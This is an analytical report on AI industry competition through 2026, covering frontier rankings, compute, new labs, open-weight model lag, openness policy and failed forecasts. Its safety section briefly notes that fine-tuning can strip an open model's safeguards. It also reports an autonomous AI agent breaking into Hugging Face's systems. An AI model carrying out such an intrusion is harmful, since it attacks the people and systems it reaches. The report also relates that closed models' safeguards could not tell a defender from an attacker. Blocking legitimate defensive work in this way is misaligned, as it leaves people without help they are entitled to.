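DeepSeek and Moonshot got close to the frontier with about a hundredth of Grok 4's training compute. Interconnects ranked labs by their best models in July 2026 and put Moonshot third, behind Anthropic and OpenAI, and put Google DeepMind seventh. Rankings like this go out of date quickly, and Google had caught up with Claude Fable 5.1 by October.

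### Startups with money and no lead

Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, co-founded Thinking Machines, and Ilya Sutskever, formerly its chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence. Both startups are among the best funded.

Thinking Machines released its first model, Inkling, in July 2026. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) says the model is not the strongest available, open or closed, and presents it as a good base for customers to train further. Inkling uses 41 billion parameters per token, and the lab trained it on 45 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb is six FLOP per parameter per token, which gives the 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the table, about half the compute used to train GPT-4.

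Thinking Machines Lab is improving fast from a low base. Its Inkling 2 Small, announced in November, scored 31 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, up from 13 for the July version, according to 智东西's *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (2026). That put it on course to be the best open-weight model from outside China, but Kimi K3.1 Pro had scored 55 two weeks earlier. In September the company was in talks to raise $5 billion to $6 billion, about half of it from Nvidia, according to Dina's *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (2026). The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* gives a valuation of at least $40 billion before the new money.

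Safe Superintelligence (SSI) aims to build a safe AI that can do everything people can, without selling ordinary products along the way. IT之家's *英伟达投资OpenAI联合创始人苏茨克维AI实验室SSI* (2026) reports that the lab raised $1 billion in September 2024, when it had ten employees, and another $2 billion in April 2025 at a valuation of $32 billion. In July 2026 Nvidia took a substantial stake, which the lab said would let it increase its compute tenfold within 12 months (Dina, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, 2026). In August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) put the lab's total funding at $7 billion and said it might be about to show its first model. No release appears to have followed by early December.

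### Shorter leads and smaller steps

GPT-4 held the ECI record for 352 days. Epoch AI found that none of the next 17 leaders lasted 100 days, and that the median lead was about seven weeks. Epoch counts any higher score as a new lead, even when the difference is within the margin of error, so a stricter count would make some leads longer.

Labs also release models more often. Cloutier and colleagues report that the average interval between frontier releases fell from 213 days to 120 and then to 51, though the last figure covers only OpenAI and Anthropic.

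Adding labs can shorten the average time between releases even if no lab speeds up. Two labs that each release a model every 100 days together release one every 50 days on average. But here each lab did speed up. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and four successors by July 9, 2026, about one every seven and a half weeks. Anthropic released top-end models about as often.

More frequent releases raise capability faster only if the steps stay the same size:

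pace = gain per release × releases per year

The periods Cloutier and colleagues use roughly match the two trends in the ECI, so we can estimate how far the frontier moved between releases.

| Period | Average days between releases | ECI points per year | ECI points per interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | 213 | 6 | 3.5 |
| Reasoning | 120 | 14 | 4.6 |
| Agentic | 51 | 14 | 2.0 |

Between the second and third periods, releases became more than twice as frequent, but the frontier kept rising at about 14 points a year. The labs mostly split the same progress across more releases. They can do this because further post-training may produce a better model without a new pre-training run.

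The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* also describes recent jumps as faster but smaller than those of GPT-4 and the first reasoning models. The comparison holds for o1-mini and o1, which each raised the record by six points or more. But jumps have not shrunk steadily since 2023. The four records before o1-mini added only about one point each, and those from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Fable 5 added an average of 1.8.

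Releasing models more often gives the public a one-time gain. If a lab improves its models continuously and releases one every 120 days, the public waits an average of 60 days for each improvement. With a release every 51 days, the average wait is about 26 days. The public frontier moves forward by about a month, or 1.3 points, and then continues at its old rate. While the schedule is changing, this can look like faster research.

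### Did rivals cause the acceleration of 2024?

The frontier did not rise during GPT-4's year in the lead. OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo, but it scored no higher than the original. Cloutier and colleagues explain that OpenAI built GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o to be cheaper and faster than GPT-4, not smarter. Given the replacement effect, we would expect this from a leader with no close rival.

Anthropic then took the record in February 2024. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI dates the acceleration of the ECI to that April, when the best score began rising 90% faster. The timing suggests that a new rival prompted the leader to move faster, but there are several reasons to doubt this.

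GPT-4 scored about six months ahead of the trend for older models, which accounts for roughly half of the year without a new record. OpenAI was also already working on reasoning before Claude 3 Opus came out. Cloutier and colleagues point to its 2023 research on rewarding each step of a solution and its hiring of the researcher Noam Brown that same year. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributes the acceleration to reasoning models.

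The date of the change is uncertain too. The research organization METR measures how long a task AI can complete. On that measure, progress sped up by 40% in October 2024, six months after the break in the ECI and a month after the first reasoning models came out. Competition may have led OpenAI to finish or release those models sooner, but we can't tell from the scores how much sooner.

More labs have entered since then, but the pace stayed near 14 points a year until late 2026. The number of close rivals also hardly changed. In mid-August 2025, three labs had a model within five points of the record and seven had one within ten. A year later, two labs were within five points and eight were within ten. The new labs mostly replaced ones that had dropped back, such as Mistral, so we can't infer from this period how a much more crowded frontier would affect the pace.

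### More attempts, each with fewer resources

More labs can speed up the frontier because they try more things. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the score of each leading lab's next model varies randomly around the same expected value, with a standard deviation of two points. The best of three models will be 1.7 points above that value on average, and the best of six will be 2.5 above it. The three extra labs therefore raise the best score by 0.8 points, or about three weeks of progress. The gain is smaller if all the labs try similar things, and larger if everyone copies the winner, because it then repeats with each generation.

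If the six labs have to share the chips that three had before, each gets half as much compute. The comparison of GPT-5 with Kimi K2 Thinking implies that each doubling of compute adds about 1.25 points. At that rate, halving every lab's compute delays progress by about a month, slightly more than the time saved by the extra attempts. The delay could be longer at the frontier, because Moonshot was following methods that others had already found.

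A newcomer with a tenth of a leader's compute would take few chips from the leaders. But by the same rough figures, it would score about four points lower and rarely beat the best of three leaders. Its main chance of affecting the frontier is to find something the larger labs have overlooked.

Anthropic's work on coding agents is the best recent example. According to Cloutier and colleagues, other companies had shown impressive agents before, but Anthropic was the first to get both the model and the surrounding software right. OpenAI's rival product was cruder, and the company was busy with other projects, such as a web browser. Customers' response gave the other labs a strong reason to follow Anthropic. Even so, the slope of the ECI's trend did not change when this period began in late 2025. The index may not capture some of what makes agents useful, or the new direction may have replaced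 progress that labs would have made elsewhere.

Rivals might also push leaders to release finished models sooner. OpenAI, with little competition, held back GPT-4 for perhaps 104 days longer than Anthropic held back Mythos. At the recent pace of progress, releasing a model that much sooner would raise the public frontier by four points, but this would again be a one-time gain. Two cases don't establish a pattern, and Anthropic's long wait shows that a lab may delay a model even when rivals are close behind.

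### Chips, money and researchers

New labs take the most from the leaders when both need something in fixed supply. High-bandwidth memory is scarce, so when one lab gets more AI chips, others get somewhat fewer. The most important case is xAI. The frontier might have advanced faster if a leading lab had been able to use the chips in SpaceX's largest data center. But Musk built up that capacity because he wanted his own lab, and without xAI some of the money might never have gone into AI.

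The newer startups have used too little capital to change the frontier's pace much yet. Safe Superintelligence's $7 billion and the most that Thinking Machines was seeking total $13 billion, less than 2% of what the four largest cloud companies planned to spend in 2026. Some of this money would probably not have gone to OpenAI or Anthropic otherwise, because Nvidia has its own reasons to fund new labs. Its investment in Safe Superintelligence won it a customer that had relied mainly on Google's chips.

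Newcomers can also reduce the leaders' profits. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist", and Lambert agrees because they affect closed labs' profits and fundraising. A closed newcomer that undercuts the leaders on price would have the same effect. Lambert doesn't think the effect is strong enough to keep OpenAI and Anthropic from being among the most valuable companies, and Anthropic's record fundraising supports his view.

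Researchers are harder to replace than money, but there is little public evidence on how new labs affect their pay or how often they change jobs. Investors valued Safe Superintelligence at about $5 billion when it had ten employees, or $500 million per person, but that was a bet on what the team would produce and is little evidence about salaries. The gap in junior pay between the leading American labs and DeepSeek doesn't show the effect of new labs either, because pay in the two countries differed before these labs began to compete.

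Losing senior people has not visibly slowed OpenAI. Sutskever left in May 2024, and OpenAI made 10 of the next 14 models to set an ECI record. The reasoning models among them may build partly on work done while he was there, and OpenAI might have done better if he had stayed.

A researcher who leaves a leading lab may also have far less compute. When Lambert suggested to researchers at Moonshot that an average OpenAI researcher might have the equivalent of a few thousand H100 chips, they were shocked. Someone whose ideas need large experiments could contribute less at a small lab, though a small lab might be the only place to test an unpopular idea. Safe Superintelligence is the clearest test of that possibility, but outsiders can't judge the result until it releases a model.

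## Will strong models keep being released openly?

How far open-weight models lag depends on which labs publish their weights and what those labs can build. If Chinese labs had kept their weights private, the lag measured on December 3, 2026, could have been almost three months longer, even though no lab would have been less capable. Epoch AI traces decisions about publishing weights to government strategy, business incentives and the beliefs of chief executives, and any of these can change quickly.

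### Why give away an expensive model?

A lab that is short of chips can reach more users by publishing its model's weights so that other companies can run it. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it announced Kimi K3, but it still planned to publish the weights the following week. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who says publishing weights lets a lab "unlock all that extra compute capacity" that others have paid for. Suppose a lab has enough chips for 100,000 customers and 300,000 want its model. It loses no sales by publishing the weights as long as its own machines stay full, although competing hosts may force it to charge less. US export controls on chips therefore give Chinese labs a stronger reason to publish, and a better supply of chips would weaken that reason.

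Labs can also keep earning money from a model after they publish it. They sell subscriptions and access through their own service, and some use license terms to get a share of what other hosts earn. For example, Meta's license for Muse Spark Open requires a company that makes more than $20 million a month to get a separate agreement before offering the model (Lambert, 2026, *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*). A host that pays such a share has to charge more than the cost of running the model, so the release puts less pressure on the leaders' prices. But Lambert expects many companies to ignore Meta's license and Meta to pursue only the worst violations.

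Some companies give away a model to sell something that people use with it, which economists call a complement. For example, Alibaba publishes its Qwen models and charges customers to run them on its cloud, according to *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The technology newsletter Stratechery sees the same strategy at the national level. Its article *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* argues that cheap AI will make robots and other manufactured goods more valuable, and China leads in making them.

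Releasing a free model can also push down rivals' prices. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so it loses little revenue when it publishes a model, while a lab that earns its money by selling access may have to charge less. *In Defense of Open Models* (2026), by an analyst at the market research firm IDC, adds that an open-weight model puts pressure on the prices paid even by companies that never use it, because they could switch to it. Outsiders can't tell how often labs intend this effect.

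Labs also benefit when many developers use their open models. Developers had published more than 150,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models by August 2026, and the company can learn from that work without paying for it. Well-known models may also help a lab recruit researchers, though there is little public evidence of how much they help.

Most of these reasons are strongest for a lab that is behind. A leading lab that can charge high prices for all the output its chips can produce has little to gain from releasing its weights and a lot to lose. Labs may therefore become less open as they catch up.

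### A model of openness and switching

In a paper revised in November 2026, Xu and colleagues use a two-period economic model to work out how open an AI developer should be when a competitor is coming. In the first period, one established developer sells access to its AI model, and a customer adapts that model for an app. In the second, an entrant offers a competing AI model, and the customer chooses between them.

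Openness here means everything that makes a model easier to adapt, including its weights, documentation and tools. In the first period, openness lowers the customer's costs, so the customer puts more effort into the app and people use the app more. In the second period, the customer can reuse some of the published material with the entrant's model, which makes switching easier. But the customer has also gained experience with the first model that doesn't carry over to the entrant's.

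The customer's effort in the first period is:

Q = (1 + η)(θ − w) / 2c

Here η is openness, θ is what the customer earns per unit of use, w is the developer's fee, and c sets the cost of adapting the model. In the second period both developers charge the same low fee, and the customer stays with the first one if:

kQ ≥ η

The term k measures how much each unit of first-period effort reduces the later cost of adapting the same developer's model. The left side of the condition is the advantage of experience, and the right side is the advantage the entrant gets from published material.

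The table uses the values from one of the paper's illustrations. The customer earns 5 per unit of use, c is 1, the developer can charge 2.5 or 0.5, and openness can be at most 1.5.

| Value of experience (k) | Most profitable strategy | Fee | Openness | Customer's effort | Second period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | "Harvest" | 2.5 | 1.5 | 3.1 | switches |
| 0.21 | "Defend" | 2.5 | 0.36 | 1.7 | stays |
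| 0.25 | "Dominate" | 0.5 | 1.29 | 5.1 | stays |

When experience is worth little, the developer can't keep the customer at a reasonable cost, so it opens its model fully, charges a high fee while it can, and accepts that the customer will leave. When experience is worth more, the developer keeps the customer by publishing less. When it is worth more still, the developer charges a low fee, which encourages so much use that the customer will stay even if the developer publishes a lot.

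With these values, the best level of openness drops from 1.5 to about 0.3 as k passes 0.19. So a small change in how attached customers are to a model can lead a developer to reverse its policy, even if nobody there has changed their mind about the merits of openness.

The model also shows how a law requiring openness could backfire. In the last row, a developer forced to open its model fully would lose the customer even at the low fee, so it would raise the fee to 2.5. The customer's effort would fall from 5.1 to 3.1 in the first period, then rise from 12.9 to 14.1 in the second because the entrant's model would be easier to adapt. Xu and colleagues call this an "openness trap" when society loses more in the first period than it gains in the second.

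The economic model leaves out the main reason for OpenAI or Anthropic to stay closed, which is that publishing the weights of the best AI model would give every rival its capabilities. It assumes that both developers' AI models are equally capable, so openness helps the entrant only by making its own model easier to adapt. It also assumes that the developer can set the fee for an open model, which is hard when other companies can host it. The economic model fits a company like Alibaba better, but nobody has measured k for any lab, so we can't use it to predict what Alibaba will do.

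### Companies have repeatedly changed course

Meta has changed course more visibly than any other company. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in an essay called "Open Source AI is the Path Forward" that open models protect privacy, become safer because many people examine them, and let the wider AI community improve Meta's work. A year later he suggested Meta would be selective about what it released, according to Hypebeast's *Mark Zuckerberg Outlines Vision for Personal Superintelligence in Public Letter*.

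In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark without releasing its weights. Fortune (2026) considered it even more proprietary than rivals' paid models, because only selected partners could build on it. Meta said it hoped to release later versions openly.

Meta resumed publishing weights on August 10 with Muse Glimmer, a small model that runs on a personal computer. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Meta also promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. Nolan suggests that Meta wanted to regain momentum after its recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Zuckerberg promised only "some" open releases in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay published the same day.

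In September, Meta would not say whether it would release Muse Spark 1.3's weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). In October it launched Muse Wonder, which it said matched ChatGPT and Claude, and at first it did not say whether it would release those weights either (Constantin, 2026, *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*). Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, then said that Meta generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) says Meta wants to keep Muse Wonder proprietary.

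Meta released Muse Spark Open on October 15, days after Muse Wonder. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says the open model had extra safety training. Lambert thinks it is Muse Spark 1.2 with that training added, which would have lowered its score on Artificial Analysis's index by only one point. If so, Meta published the weights at least 66 days after it began offering the model.

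By late 2026, Meta was keeping its best model closed and giving away an older one. OpenAI and Google have also published smaller models while keeping their strongest ones closed. Lambert estimates that Muse Spark Open roughly halved the gap between the best American and Chinese open-weight models. But it was weaker than Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, so it did not shorten the lag between open-weight models and the frontier.

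Chinese companies have moved both toward and away from open release. Baidu had been committed to closed models, but it published the weights of ERNIE 4.5 after DeepSeek released R1, and cited DeepSeek as a reason. Alibaba stopped publishing the weights of its leading models in early 2026. In July it announced Qwen3.8 Max and said it would release the weights soon. Stratechery suspects this was a response to a speech a few days earlier in which China's president, Xi Jinping, called for open source and sharing. But in mid-November Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without publishing its weights, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). Either Xi's speech had less influence than Stratechery thought, or Alibaba plans to publish the weights later.

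Moonshot has been more consistent. It promised to release Kimi K3's weights within 11 days of announcing the model, and it published K3.1 Pro's weights 12 days after it began selling access. Such a delay briefly makes Moonshot the only seller and adds less than two weeks to the lag.

The pattern since 2024 suggests that strong open-weight models will keep appearing, but that companies close to the frontier will hold back their best ones. Moonshot is the main test of this. It has few chips and good reason to publish its weights, but its K3.1 Pro is close enough to the leading models that the company might earn more by keeping the next one closed.

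### The American debate over Chinese models

After Kimi K3 came out, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly asked the US government to restrict open-weight models whose developers had distilled American models without permission. On July 24, 2026, a coalition including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face and Mistral published a letter against premature restrictions. The signers wanted policymakers to distinguish legitimate distillation from misappropriation. They argued that open weights strengthen competition and help customers avoid depending on one supplier.

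Both sides had money at stake. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with the models they wanted to restrict. Among the signers, Nvidia sells the chips that run open-weight models, Microsoft hosts such models on its cloud, and Meta and Mistral develop their own.

Zuckerberg supports export controls on chips but opposes restrictions on foreign open-weight models, and would rather make American ones better. He says stricter rules on training data put American labs at a disadvantage. He also defends distillation on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". But the Trump administration had vowed to crack down on Chinese companies that distill American models, according to *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (Chan, Associated Press, 2026).

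The US security agencies' September advisory on Chinese distillation did not ban anything. Distillation isn't illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using it to build competing models. By October, however, the government had barred federal agencies from using DeepSeek, TechCentral.ie reported.

Stratechery proposes the opposite policy, a law that would stop labs from forbidding distillation, at least by American companies, and in return confirm the labs' right to train on other people's data. American developers of open-weight models generally obey the leading labs' terms, so they can't distill the best American models, and they sometimes learn from Chinese models that may have been distilled from them. The law could improve American open-weight models, but it would also make the leading labs' models easier to copy, and those labs might then earn less from each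 new model.

European law gives companies a reason to open their weaker models but not their strongest. The EU's AI Act exempts genuinely open-source models from some documentation requirements, but not if they pose what the law calls systemic risk, a category aimed at the most capable models.

### China's draft export controls

China has encouraged open releases, but on October 16, 2026, it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim of the controls was to prevent misuse.

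The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, which seems to protect models such as Kimi K3 that anyone can already download. But a new model isn't public until its developer releases it. The draft provides simplified licensing for open-source exports, so a lab might need permission before it publishes a model that uses a listed technology. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of these technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

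The effect will depend on how officials use the license. If they approve every release within days, little will change. But they could block a particular model without announcing a change of policy, for example if they thought its hacking capabilities were too dangerous or its design too valuable to share.

### The safety case for limits

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer watch for misuse, block users or withdraw the model, as the developer of a closed model can. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes the consequences. Users can remove a model's safeguards by training it further, and anyone can then share the altered version. Even harmless further training can weaken safeguards. If the developer later finds a flaw, it can publish a corrected model but can't make anyone install it.

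Tse and colleagues therefore want developers of open-weight models to act at lower levels of dangerous capability than developers of closed models. Their proposal carries some weight because Z.ai, which publishes some of the strongest open-weight models, helped write it. They don't oppose open releases in general.

They also limit the claim in two ways. The largest open-weight models need so much computing power that the added risk comes mainly from well-resourced attackers. They also found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes people more likely to lose control of AI, so their framework leaves that risk out.

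Meta trained Muse Spark Open to resist misuse, but also recommends that anyone who offers the model add further safeguards. A company building a product may follow this advice, but a criminal has no reason to.

### The case against limits

The competition argument is that restrictions would protect the leading labs from cheaper rivals. IDC argues that the labs already control access to their models, so they can limit heavy use, suspend accounts and enforce their contracts. It adds that two models may behave alike even if neither was copied from the other, so similarity is poor evidence of theft. A rule based on similarity would let the leading labs claim ownership of general progress.

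IDC's first point is weak, because Anthropic attributes tens of millions of exchanges to Chinese labs despite its access controls. Stratechery, which also opposes restrictions, says distillation is nearly impossible to stop. But a ban on the resulting models might not work either, because nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

The security argument for open release is that defenders need strong models they can run themselves. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, said an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Its security team first tried American models, but their safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. It then used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own machines to analyze more than 17,000 log entries. Running the model locally also kept the attackers' data and stolen passwords from leaving the company.

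The incident is good evidence that safeguards can hinder defenders, but closed labs could partly fix this by giving trusted defenders fuller access. Anthropic already offers approved organizations this kind of access to Mythos 5.2. It works less well for a small company that hasn't applied before an attack begins, or for one that can't send its data elsewhere.

Zuckerberg argues more broadly that the most dangerous outcome is for leading labs to train powerful models and keep them for themselves. Publishing the weights would prevent this, but so would selling access to a closed model. His argument is therefore a better case against secret models than for open weights, and it doesn't conflict with Meta's decision to keep Muse Wonder closed.

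Delaying the release of weights would address some of the concerns on both sides. If labs sold access to a model for six months before releasing its weights, defenders could use it to find and fix security flaws first. Researchers and small companies would still get the weights, but later. Such a rule would not have much effect unless it bound Chinese labs.

### What each outcome would do to the lag

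If the current pattern continues, open models will probably stay around four to six months behind the leaders on the Epoch Capabilities Index, unless the gap in computing power widens. The leaders would then compete both with companies selling access to open models at low prices and with labs trying to overtake them.

If Chinese labs stopped releasing weights but kept selling access, the open-weight lag would jump to that of the best American or European open model. Pressure on the leading labs would not fall as much, because customers could still buy access to the Chinese models. But each model would have a single seller, which could charge more than competing hosts do and might not have enough chips to meet demand. Some customers would refuse to send their data to China. The pressure on prices would therefore weaken more than the pressure to stay ahead on capability. New labs such as Thinking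 Machines would also lose a source of training data.

A US ban on Chinese open-weight models would leave the worldwide lag unchanged. For American companies that obeyed it, the lag on December 3 would have been 177 days, set by Amazon's Ergo, rather than 93. The leaders would keep more of their US revenue but face the same competitors abroad. They might spend the extra money on research, or feel less need to hurry.

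If labs had to wait six months before publishing a model's weights, a lab like Moonshot, which now waits 12 days, would publish them nearly six months later. The leaders would still compete with the model from its first day on sale, but only Moonshot would be selling it until the weights came out.

A single company could also shorten the lag between open-weight and closed models. In October 2026 Lambert ranked Meta's Muse Wonder behind Claude Opus 5.5 and about level with GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon on traditional benchmarks. If Meta had published the model's weights, open-weight models would immediately have been almost level with the closed frontier.

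## Why have confident forecasts been wrong?

Since 2023, people have predicted that open-weight models would overtake closed ones, take the leading labs' customers and end heavy spending on AI. None of this had happened by December 2026. Some who expected the leaders to widen their lead were wrong too. The forecasts that proved right were mostly about things that change smoothly over a few months, such as capital spending.

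### The Google memo

In early April 2023, Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google, circulated an internal memo titled "We have no moat. And neither does OpenAI", according to Fortune (2023). A moat is an advantage that keeps competitors away. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the leaked text in May.

Sernau had watched what outsiders did with Meta's LLaMA model after its weights leaked that March. Many of them used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of corrections to them. That cost about $100 and took less than a day. A group of universities spent $300 training Vicuna, which seemed to match Google's Bard chatbot. Sernau concluded that giant models were slowing Google down and that people would not pay for a restricted model if a free one was about as good. He thought open models would eventually eclipse OpenAI unless it changed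 its approach.

Sernau mistook similar answers in short chats for similar capability. In one test he cited, more than half the time users preferred Koala, an open model, to ChatGPT or had no preference. The comparison of Vicuna with Bard used GPT-4, a closed model, as the judge, and Sernau himself called the method suspect. In later tests by Cloutier and colleagues, no open-weight model matched GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT, until July 2024, 15 months after Sernau wrote.

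Sernau also thought small models would win because developers could improve them faster, and he urged Google to take models with fewer than 20 billion parameters more seriously. But open-weight developers got close to the frontier partly by building very large models of their own. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters, 140 times Sernau's threshold.

His claim about customers is harder to score because it has a condition. People were still paying in August 2026, when Anthropic's annualized revenue was more than $65 billion, but the free models were still months behind. The prediction about OpenAI has no date, so it can never be proved wrong.

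Parts of the memo were right. Sernau wrote that Google could not keep its methods secret while its researchers kept leaving for other companies, and labs have since copied each other's methods within months. He also noticed that Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT conversations users posted online, an early case of distillation. But Patel and Ahmad disagreed with the memo when they published it, and so did other researchers they asked.

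### Meta's plan to lead from 2025

In his July 2024 essay "Open Source AI is the Path Forward", Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Meta expected future Llama models to be the most advanced in the industry from 2025. Meta's recent progress made this plausible. Its best model's score on the tests that Cloutier and colleagues used had more than doubled in a year. According to Raschka, Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind the closed frontier at release.

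Llama 4 Maverick, released in April 2025, was almost 12 points below the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and no Llama model took the lead. In August 2026 The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) wrote that Meta had struggled to keep up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. By then Meta had also stopped publishing the weights of its best models. Fortune (2026) credits Llama with giving Meta influence over other developers, while rivals earned more by selling access to their models.

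Zuckerberg made his forecast when the frontier was barely moving. Seven weeks later, OpenAI released o1-preview and progress sped up. Zuckerberg knew more about Meta's plans than any outsider, but he could not know what OpenAI was about to release. He also had a reason to sound optimistic, because developers are more likely to build on a model they expect to become the best.

### DeepSeek-R1 and the end of heavy spending

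When DeepSeek-R1 set off a stock market sell-off in January 2025, many investors feared that cloud companies would cut the billions they had pledged to spend. In a Bloomberg article carried by Insurance Journal a year later, Eric Diton, who runs a wealth-management firm, recalled people thinking that Nvidia would not "be able to sell these expensive chips". But cloud companies spent more, and Nvidia's shares rose 58% in the year after the sell-off.

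People who feared that labs would buy fewer chips if each model took less computing assumed that labs wanted a fixed amount of AI. Labs instead used the savings to build better models and serve more customers.

However, Nvidia's shares could have fallen 17% even if most investors still thought its customers were unlikely to cut spending. Suppose investors expected Nvidia to lose half its value if those cuts happened. A 17% fall would then mean that they had raised the probability of cuts by only 34 percentage points.

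Analysts underestimated spending even after a year of rising budgets. In January 2026, their average estimate was that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta would spend roughly $475 billion that year. Fitzgerald counts more than $515 billion spent by the end of September, and the companies then planned to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in the full year. The analysts' estimate was about $250 billion below that plan, a gap roughly equal to what the four companies spent in all of 2024.

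### A straight line to zero

In June 2026, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) plotted how far open-weight models lagged behind the frontier on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. The lag had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and a straight line through the data reached zero around December 3. Dborin, who founded the AI company Doubleword, joked about readers fleeing to a remote island.

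When the day came, the best open-weight model was 93 days behind on the Progress Index, a related index from the same company.

Dborin had explained in the same post why the projection might fail. He repeated the analysis on 18 benchmarks and found that the average lag had stayed just under five months throughout. Much of the narrowing was in coding, where the lag had fallen from 15 months to one or two. On most other benchmarks, the lag had grown slightly. A forecast that the lag would stay at about five months would have missed the Progress Index result by two months instead of three.

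The date also depended heavily on the last few models. On the same index, yaroslavvb measured a peak lag of 9.8 months, for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024. A line from that peak to DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was 2.2 months behind in April 2026, reaches zero in September 2026. Drawing the line to GLM-5.2 instead, which was 3.4 months behind in June, moves the date half a year later, to the spring of 2027.

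Followers catch up partly by copying, which can't take them past the models they copy. A straight-line forecast of the gap also ignores this limit and continues past zero. Dborin's would have put open-weight models in the lead from December 4, and further ahead every month after that.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) contains figures that could tempt someone into a similar projection. Researchers measure how long a task a model can complete about half the time. For open-weight models this length doubled every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models, which could handle tasks 1.74 times as long. If both rates continued, open-weight models would catch up after t months, where:

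2^(t/3.9) = 1.74 × 2^(t/5.5)

The solution is about 11 months, which would be summer 2027. Mozilla does not make this forecast, and its observation that the gap "resets every release cycle" is a good reason not to.

### A forecast that no event could contradict

In March 2026, Grogan wrote that the era of large general-purpose models as a business was over. He said open models had reached frontier performance and the financing behind the leading labs was collapsing. He insisted that this was "not a prediction" but a description of what had already happened.

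It was inaccurate as a description. Between January and May 2026, open-weight models averaged 8 ECI points behind the frontier, a gap that Epoch AI compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Grogan's strongest evidence was the cost of training. In 2024 Dario Amodei expected frontier training runs to cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2025 or 2026. DeepSeek reportedly trained R1 for less than $6 million, about a thousandth as much. But Amodei was estimating the cost of a new frontier model, and it is much cheaper to match a model that OpenAI has already released, as R1 did.

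Grogan also argued that the labs' valuations made sense only if investors expected a monopoly. Anthropic's valuation of $380 billion in February 2026 was 42 times its annualized revenue at the end of 2025. By August its revenue had grown enough that the same valuation would have been less than six times revenue. Grogan expected public investors to judge the labs more harshly once they could buy shares, but Anthropic raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public in November. Its share price may still fall, so this part of the forecast is unresolved.

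He described Meta's commitment to open weights as "undiminished under competitive pressure". A month later, Meta launched Muse Spark without releasing its weights.

Grogan wrote that his argument would stand whether Anthropic won or lost its lawsuit against the US government, which had excluded the company from government contracts. It would also stand whether or not labs returned to larger training runs. Readers therefore can't tell what he would accept as evidence that he was wrong.

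### Forecasts that held

These failures are famous or easy to find, so we can't infer from them how often forecasts about open-weight models fail. Less dramatic forecasts have often done better.

In February 2026, Epoch AI projected that the largest cloud companies' capital expenditure would be $155.1 billion in the first quarter. It was $156.1 billion, according to Bogaart and colleagues, so the error was less than 1%. A forecast of no change from the previous quarter's $140.6 billion would have been 10% too low.

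This was a fairly easy test, because the quarter had already begun and companies plan data centers years ahead. Epoch AI's projection of $770 billion for all of 2026 is harder to score, because its measure seems to be broader than Fitzgerald's, whose figures imply only about $133 billion for the first quarter. If the ratio between the two measures holds all year, the companies' plans amount to roughly $860 billion on Epoch AI's measure, and the projection will be about 10% too low, though still far closer than the analysts' estimate.

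Epoch AI's trend line for the ECI only just held, because Claude Fable 5.2 scored at the very top of its 90% interval.

In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Nathan Lambert predicted that open-weight labs would keep pace on well-established benchmarks, and so far they have. He was also surprised that the best closed models had not pulled further ahead since mid-2025, given how much more compute their developers had. People who, like Lambert, had expected a larger lead made the opposite mistake to Sernau's and overestimated what large amounts of compute can do.

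Lambert also bet that Chinese open-weight labs would run into funding difficulties "as soon as later this year", and that the effects would show in their models three to nine months afterward. Four of these labs had raised roughly $16 billion, and none had visibly run out of money by early December, although Z.ai's share price had fallen sharply. The bet is hard to prove wrong because "as soon as" also allows the difficulties to begin in 2027 or later.

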